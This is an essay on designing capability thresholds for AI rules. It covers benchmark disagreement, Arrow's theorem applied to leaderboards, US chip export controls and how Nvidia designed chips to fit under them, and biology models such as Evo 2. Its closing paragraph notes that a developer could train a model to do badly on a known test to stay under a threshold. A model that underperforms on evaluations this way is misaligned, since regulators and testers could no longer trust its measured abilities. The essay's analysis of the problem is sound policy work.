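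Kendall's τ measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs that both rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. After training, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Ignoring ties, this means that one model was better on both benchmarks in an average of 76% of model pairs before training and 88% afterwards, so the share of incomparable pairs halved from 24% to 12%. If the scores followed a normal distribution with equal correlations, the share of pairs in which one model dominates the other across ten tests would rise from about 38% to 68%.

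The general factor also grew, with the first principal component's share of the variance rising from 70% to 86%, and to 93% among models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Even on tests of the same subject, rankings had differed at first. For the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) brought rankings on these two tests closer together using a method that needs no separate training data.

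These results support using a general measure, especially for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it for a particular purpose, so what it could do after training matters more than what it does when released. Zhang and colleagues also found that a base model's perplexity before the extra training predicted its benchmark results afterwards, with an average τ of 0.78. The average was only 0.51 for models already trained to follow instructions.

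The models had at most 14 billion parameters, however, and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests of language, common sense or school subjects. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, and such a wide range of sizes makes any general factor look larger. Nobody has shown that a few rounds of practice would make frontier models' rankings in virology and hacking more alike. The procedure is also awkward for dangerous abilities, because testers would have to train the model to do what the test is meant to detect.

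### Arrow's theorem and forced rankings

Leaderboards usually rank every model, even when neither of two models dominates the other. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 and Astra the same overall index score, 53, although Fable did better on AA-Briefcase and a scientific programming test, and Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. If the tie was exact, doubling the 10% weight of Terminal-Bench 4.0 would have put Astra 0.8 points ahead. A later version of the index, described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, drops the scientific programming test and adds Terminal-Bench-Science, on which Astra has a large lead in Anthropic's table.

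One way to avoid arguments over weights and scales is to use only the order of the models on each test, as if the tests were voters and the models were candidates. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such method has a flaw. With at least three models and two tests, no rule can always produce a complete and consistent ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- It works for any combination of rankings on the separate tests.
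- If every test ranks X above Y, so does the overall ranking.
- No single test always determines the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how the tests rank those two models.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to AI benchmarks and give an example with three models and nine tests:

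| Number of tests | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

A common rule ranks models by win rate, the share of comparisons that each one wins. Among the three models, X and Y tie with ten wins each. If a fourth model is added that loses to Y on all nine tests but to X on only six, Y gains three more wins than X and moves ahead. This breaks the fourth condition, because the order of X and Y on each test has not changed.

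A majority vote on each pair meets the fourth condition but can produce a cycle. In the same table, X beats Y on six tests, Y beats Z on seven, and Z beats X on five. Dominance also meets all four conditions and never produces a cycle, but it does not always give a complete ranking, and here it leaves X, Y and Z unranked.

Circles occur in practice. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examined language models' results on the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam. It searched through combinations of measures of accuracy, speed and answer length, and found a circle in 51 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding a model could reverse the order of two others under a rule based on average rank.

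But Gordienko and colleagues argue that Arrow's first condition is too strong, since real tests don't disagree in every possible way. They describe patterns under which a majority vote always gives a consistent ranking. In one pattern, the models can be lined up, for instance by size, so that each measure ranks models lower the further they are from that measure's best point on the line. Across many sets of models, a majority vote among three accuracy measures gave a consistent ranking every time. With one accuracy measure and two efficiency measures, it did so 81% of the time.

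The agreement between the accuracy measures is weaker evidence than it seems that models can be ranked by capability alone. The measures score the same answers to the same questions with slightly different formatting rules, so they were bound to agree. Model rankings on biology and hacking tests may differ far more.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to average scores, because they use the size of each gap between models as well as the order. Adding a model cannot change another model's average. However, the ranking depends on the scale of each test. Suppose X scores 80% and 50% on two tests of yes-or-no questions, and Y scores 60% and 66%. X has the higher average, 65% against 63%. If someone replaces half of the first test's answer key with random answers, the expected scores on that test fall to 65% for X and 55% for Y. X is still better on the first test and Y on the second, but Y now has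 the higher average, 60.5% against 57.5%.

Zhang and Hardt used changes of this kind to measure how fragile rankings are, searching for the mixture of noise that would disturb a ranking most while leaving the expected order on each test unchanged. They could reverse the order of 54% of all pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose tests ranked models very differently, and 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tests ranked them more similarly. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between disagreement among the tests' rankings and fragility was 0.96. These are worst cases, and some involved making nearly all the answers to a test random. When at least half of each test's answers had to stay intact, the share of pairs that could be reversed on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%.

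Item response theory puts results on a common scale more carefully than a plain average does, but the choice of scale and tests still affects which of two incomparable models ranks higher. For example, the order of GPT-4.5 and o3 reversed when the measure changed.

A fixed threshold avoids Arrow's problem because it does not rank models. Whether X scores at least 70 in biology depends only on X, so a new competitor can't change the answer. The same is true of a cut-off on an average and of a trigger region with many corners. But if a duty applies to "the ten best models" or to any model that "advances the frontier", whether X has that duty can depend on which other models are in the comparison.

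### Dominance across many tasks

Ranking every model may be too ambitious, but ordinary dominance can be too cautious, especially when a test consists of many separate tasks. If a model must do at least as well on every task, one lucky success can save an otherwise worse model from being dominated. Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, offer a compromise. They compare classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, by both accuracy and speed on several data sets. Two of the classifiers in their example have these results:

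| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75%, slow | 85%, fast | 91%, fast | 96%, slow |
| Second | 99%, slow | 91%, fast | 85%, fast | 75%, slow |

Each classifier is more accurate on two of the four data sets, so neither dominates. But if the data sets are equally likely examples of the work a classifier might have to do, only the overall spread of results matters, not which data set each result came from. Both classifiers have one slow result with 75% accuracy and two fast results with 85% and 91% accuracy. Each also has a second slow result, with 96% accuracy for the first classifier and 99% for the second, so the second classifier is better.

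Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) extends this reasoning. One model is at least as good as another if its average value is at least as high under every way of valuing the results that respects what is known about them. That includes the size of differences in accuracy, but only the order of categories like "fast" and "slow". The GSD-front is the set of models that no other model beats under GSD. Jansen and colleagues proved that it is never larger than the Pareto front, the set left by ordinary dominance, so the method can rank some pairs of models without choosing weights. The GSD-front builds on *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022), which compared classifiers by three criteria on 16 data sets.

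For safety testing, the method would suit a large set of hacking challenges that represent the many systems an attacker might face. A developer could not use it to swap a biology result for a hacking result. If biology and hacking count as separate criteria, models A and B remain incomparable, because some people would care more about A's lead in biology and others would care more about B's lead in hacking.

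Jansen and colleagues also provide a statistical test, whose starting assumption is that some existing model is at least as good as the new one. The new model is placed on the front only if the data reject this assumption for every competitor. That is sensible for judging whether an invention improves on earlier ones. But a developer that wants to clear a new model because an older, safe model dominates it should start from the opposite assumption. Otherwise, the developer could clear a model just because a small, noisy test failed to detect its strengths.

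### Disagreements near the boundary

Even real, well-measured incomparability affects a safety decision only if the competing rules would treat a particular model differently.

Two arbitrary rules, applied to Anthropic's table, can illustrate this. One imposes a duty on models that average at least 55% on the seven benchmarks, and the other on models that score at least 55% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Despite the seven incomparable pairs, both rules cover the same four models and exclude only Fable 5.1. If both cut-offs rise to 61%, the rules disagree only about Astra. It averages 60.0% but scores 68.1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, so only the second rule covers it.

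The number of incomparable pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much the choice of rule matters. A regulator would learn more by applying the rival rules to every recent model and counting the models on which they disagree. The count would change over time. The rules may agree completely while all the leading models are well short of a threshold, and may start to disagree just as the first dangerous models arrive. A company at the frontier may pass through the range where the rules disagree within months, but slower developers will reach it later, each with its own mixture of strengths.

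Testing effort should also go to models near the boundary. More runs on a model far from the boundary may settle its rank without affecting its safeguards. For a model like Astra in the second example, another point or two on the average would decide whether the first rule applied.

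## Which thresholds are easier to design around

A company that knows where a threshold is can design a product to fall just below it, and how much it has to give up depends on the form of the rule. Chip makers have done this openly since 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports to China of the chips used to train and run large AI models. Like AI models, chips have several strengths, so these restrictions are a real test of rules for products that cannot be ranked on one scale.

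### The chips that kept their power

The original rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), set two main cut-offs, and a chip came under the new controls only if it reached both. The first was a processing power of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches this with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Later rules call this measure total processing performance (TPP). The second was a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips. Link speed matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

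Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon had two new products for China:

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | no |

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the A800 and H800 as basically identical to the chips they replaced. Nvidia slowed the links between chips and, in the H800, also cut a kind of high-precision arithmetic that matters more to scientists than to AI developers. The H800 had more than three times the rule's threshold for processing power, and it could have had thirty times as much without coming under the controls. When a rule covers only chips that exceed both thresholds, a maker can avoid it by lowering whichever feature is easiest to give up, then keep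 improving the other without limit.

The rule did not work because processing power and clever software can partly make up for a slow link, so the chips were still useful for training. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s and reorganised its training to lose less time to communication between chips. By October 2023 the US government had concluded that chips below its limits could offer "nearly comparable" training capability.

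### Three ways to come under the controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test, which, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out, was the one Nvidia had designed around. In its place came performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, described the result as a restriction on chips that exceed "either of the two parameters". The actual rule is more complicated. It has two tiers with different duties, but a data-centre chip falls into one of them if it reaches any of these three profiles:

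| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 | any |
| 2,400 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 3.2 |

This is a trigger region with three minimal profiles, the same form that a profile threshold for AI models would take.

The density threshold is meant to stop buyers from pooling less powerful chips. With a single cut-off at 4,800, a company could buy four chips rated at 4,000 and have slightly more processing power than an H100. Under the 2023 rule, a chip rated at 4,000 escapes the controls only if its density is below 1.6. It would then need more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, about three times the area of an H100, and nobody would want to build a chip that large.

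Nvidia again designed chips to fit, and each came close to one of the new lines:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | How it escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Under 2,400, and under 3.2 on density |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Under 2,400, and under 3.2 on density |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | Under 1,600 |

This time Nvidia had to give up much more processing power. The H20 is the same size as the H100 but has 15% of its processing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the best chip available in the United States at the end of 2025 with the best one each rule would have let Nvidia export. The US chip has 3.54 times the TPP of the chip allowed under the 2022 rule and 23.6 times that of the chip allowed under the later limits.

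But TPP leaves out memory, and the H20 can read its memory faster than the H100. That helps when running a finished model, because the chip reads the model's weights repeatedly as it generates output. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that the 2023 update covered the relevant chips, so smuggling replaced legal circumvention. That is fair for training, but the H20 was legal and had fast memory, which the rule did not measure.

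### The price of an "either" rule

An "either" rule prevents makers from avoiding coverage by keeping just one feature below its cut-off, but it covers more products that pose little danger. If a tenth of all chips reach each of two cut-offs and the two features are unrelated, a "both" rule covers 1% of chips and an "either" rule covers 19%.

In the 2023 rule, the harmless products were mostly gaming chips, which need a lot of processing power to draw realistic scenes. The Bureau exempted chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. More powerful gaming chips could go to China without a licence only after the exporter had notified the Bureau and given it 25 days to object. Exemptions like this can create a new loophole, since a maker decides how to market a chip, but the 4,800 ceiling limits how powerful an exempt chip can be.

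Another way to make a broad rule workable is to attach a light duty to it. The 2022 rule also contained an "either" test that covered any chip with at least 8 trillion operations per second or a link speed of at least 150 gigabytes per second. Many recent phone chips exceed the first figure. The test did not disrupt ordinary trade, because it mainly affected exports to a few countries such as Iran and North Korea.

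### The rule at the end of 2026

The 2023 thresholds still apply, but a newer rule determines how the government reviews applications to export chips above them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review exports to China case by case if a chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip that reaches either figure faces a presumption of denial. The rule therefore covers memory bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had left out, an omission the H20's design had exploited.

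The rule also has two provisions that make it harder to design around. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a company can't create a new one to fit under the limits. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment, whereas the 2022 rule relied on the highest figures in the manufacturer's brochure. Here the government set the limits around existing products. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify, though the MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

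These limits are much looser than the old ones. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that allowing the H200 returns the gap in processing power to 3.54 times, the same as under the 2022 rule. A rule with high cut-offs can be permissive even if it is hard to design around.

Chinese companies could also avoid importing chips by renting them in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the threshold for certain access as 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s. Because this threshold applies to total computing power, companies can't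 avoid it by dividing the same computing power among smaller chips. The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because buyers there might pass chips on.

For now, little of this affects Nvidia's direct sales to China. The company has stopped shipping licensed chips there, after selling $2.4 billion worth in its latest quarter (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

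### Biological models below every general threshold

Some AI models fall below general thresholds without anyone intending it. The US executive order of October 2023 tried to account for this by setting a lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA. It required developers to tell the government about the training, security and safety tests of these models if they were trained with more than 10^23 operations, compared with 10^26 for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

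There are two figures because a model of DNA doesn't have to learn English, law or programming, so it can excel in its own field with far less computing power. A single threshold at 10^26 would have missed every such model, while one at 10^23 would have covered many ordinary language models, including GPT-3 from 2020, which took about three times that much to train.

For example, the nonprofit Arc Institute released Evo 2 in 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which implies about 2.2 × 10^24 training operations. That is 22 times the order's biological threshold but 2% of its general one. Evo 2 can predict the effects of mutations and write new stretches of DNA, but it can't answer a question in English.

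General measures reveal almost nothing about a DNA model such as Evo 2. It can't take the tests behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it would have no score. Its pretraining loss can't be compared with a loss on computer code, because DNA has only four letters and even blind guessing gives a loss of 1.39 per letter. A separate threshold for biology would work better only if testers chose suitable tests, since Evo 2 would also fail a written virology exam.

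There is some evidence that these models are dangerous, but it is limited. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Of the roughly 300 designs they tested, 16 produced working viruses. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers had an expert laboratory and a well-studied natural virus to start from. A month later, Microsoft researchers showed that freely available protein-design tools could rewrite the sequences of known toxins so that DNA suppliers' screening software missed many of them. The researchers did not make the toxins, so it is uncertain how many would have worked. The suppliers have since improved their software.

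The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from Evo 2's training data. Another team restored some of the model's capability on these viruses by training it further on 110 that infect people. The altered model could pick out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus evade immunity, but only slightly better than chance.

None of the main laws on frontier AI covers Evo 2. Training it took less than a quarter of the computing power set as the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of the figure in California and New York. Lowering the thresholds would not bring it under these laws, because they apply only to general-purpose models. The European Commission's power to designate models below the EU threshold has the same limit. Companies' policies apply only to their own models.

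Bringing back the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations would cover Evo 2, but that threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological data. A developer could have used 10^25 operations with 40% of the data from biology. The model would then have had forty times the threshold amount of biological training without being covered. Adding the other data costs money, but it need not make the model any worse at biology. The threshold would also miss some useful protein-design tools, which have only a few million parameters and fall far below 10^23. Yet it would increasingly cover university laboratories doing harmless work, because a hundred H200s running at 40% of their top speed can perform 10^23 operations in about a month.

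### What a developer has to give up

Model C from the invented table, which scores 80 in both biology and hacking, illustrates what it takes to get below each kind of threshold. Suppose every cut-off is 70 and scores are whole numbers.

| The duty applies if the model scores | Smallest change that avoids it | What C can keep |
|---|---|---|
| at least 70 on both | One ability falls to 69 | 80 in the other |
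| at least 70 on average | The two scores fall by 21 points in total | 80 in one, if the other falls to 59 |
| at least 70 on either | Both abilities fall to 69 | Nothing above 69 |

The "both" rule is the easiest to avoid, as it was for Nvidia. The average is harder to avoid, but the developer can choose where to lose the points and will choose the ability that customers value least. Only the "either" rule limits every ability.

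A developer could also split C into two models, such as A and B. Both average 57.5, so a cut-off of 58 on the average covers neither, yet a customer who uses both has 75 in each ability. The same problem arises with pooled chips. An "either" rule at 70 covers both models, while whoever applies a rule based on averages would have to consider all the models that a customer can combine.

Designing around a threshold is sometimes harmless. If a developer keeps its model's biology ability below a well-chosen cut-off, the model can't help much with a biological weapon, so the threshold has achieved its purpose. The A800 was a problem because slowing its link took it out of the rule but left it nearly as useful for training. With a good threshold, the easiest way to avoid the rule also removes the danger. "Either" rules do this better than the others when each ability is dangerous by itself, but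 they still miss combinations like D's and any ability that nobody measures.

This applies to models only to the extent that developers can lower one ability without affecting the rest. Nvidia's engineers could slow a link without changing the processor. Most of an AI model's abilities come from the same training, and the positive correlations between benchmarks suggest that they are harder to separate. Specialised knowledge is an exception. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text about biological threats from the training data of several small language models. These models knew much less about the subject than models trained on the unfiltered data, but did about as well on unrelated tests.

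Hacking ability is probably much harder to remove, because it draws on the programming skill that customers pay for. A developer that wanted to stay under a hacking threshold might have to make its main product worse, which would give it a stronger reason to accept the safeguards or dispute the test.

Developers can also get under a threshold by hiding a model's ability instead of giving it up, an option chipmakers mostly lack. A laboratory can measure a chip's link speed directly, but a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, much as it could inflate the model's loss. The 2022 chip rule addressed a version of this trick by counting any link speed that a chip was "programmable to have". The equivalent for AI would be to test a model again after further training, as the team that retrained Evo 2 did.
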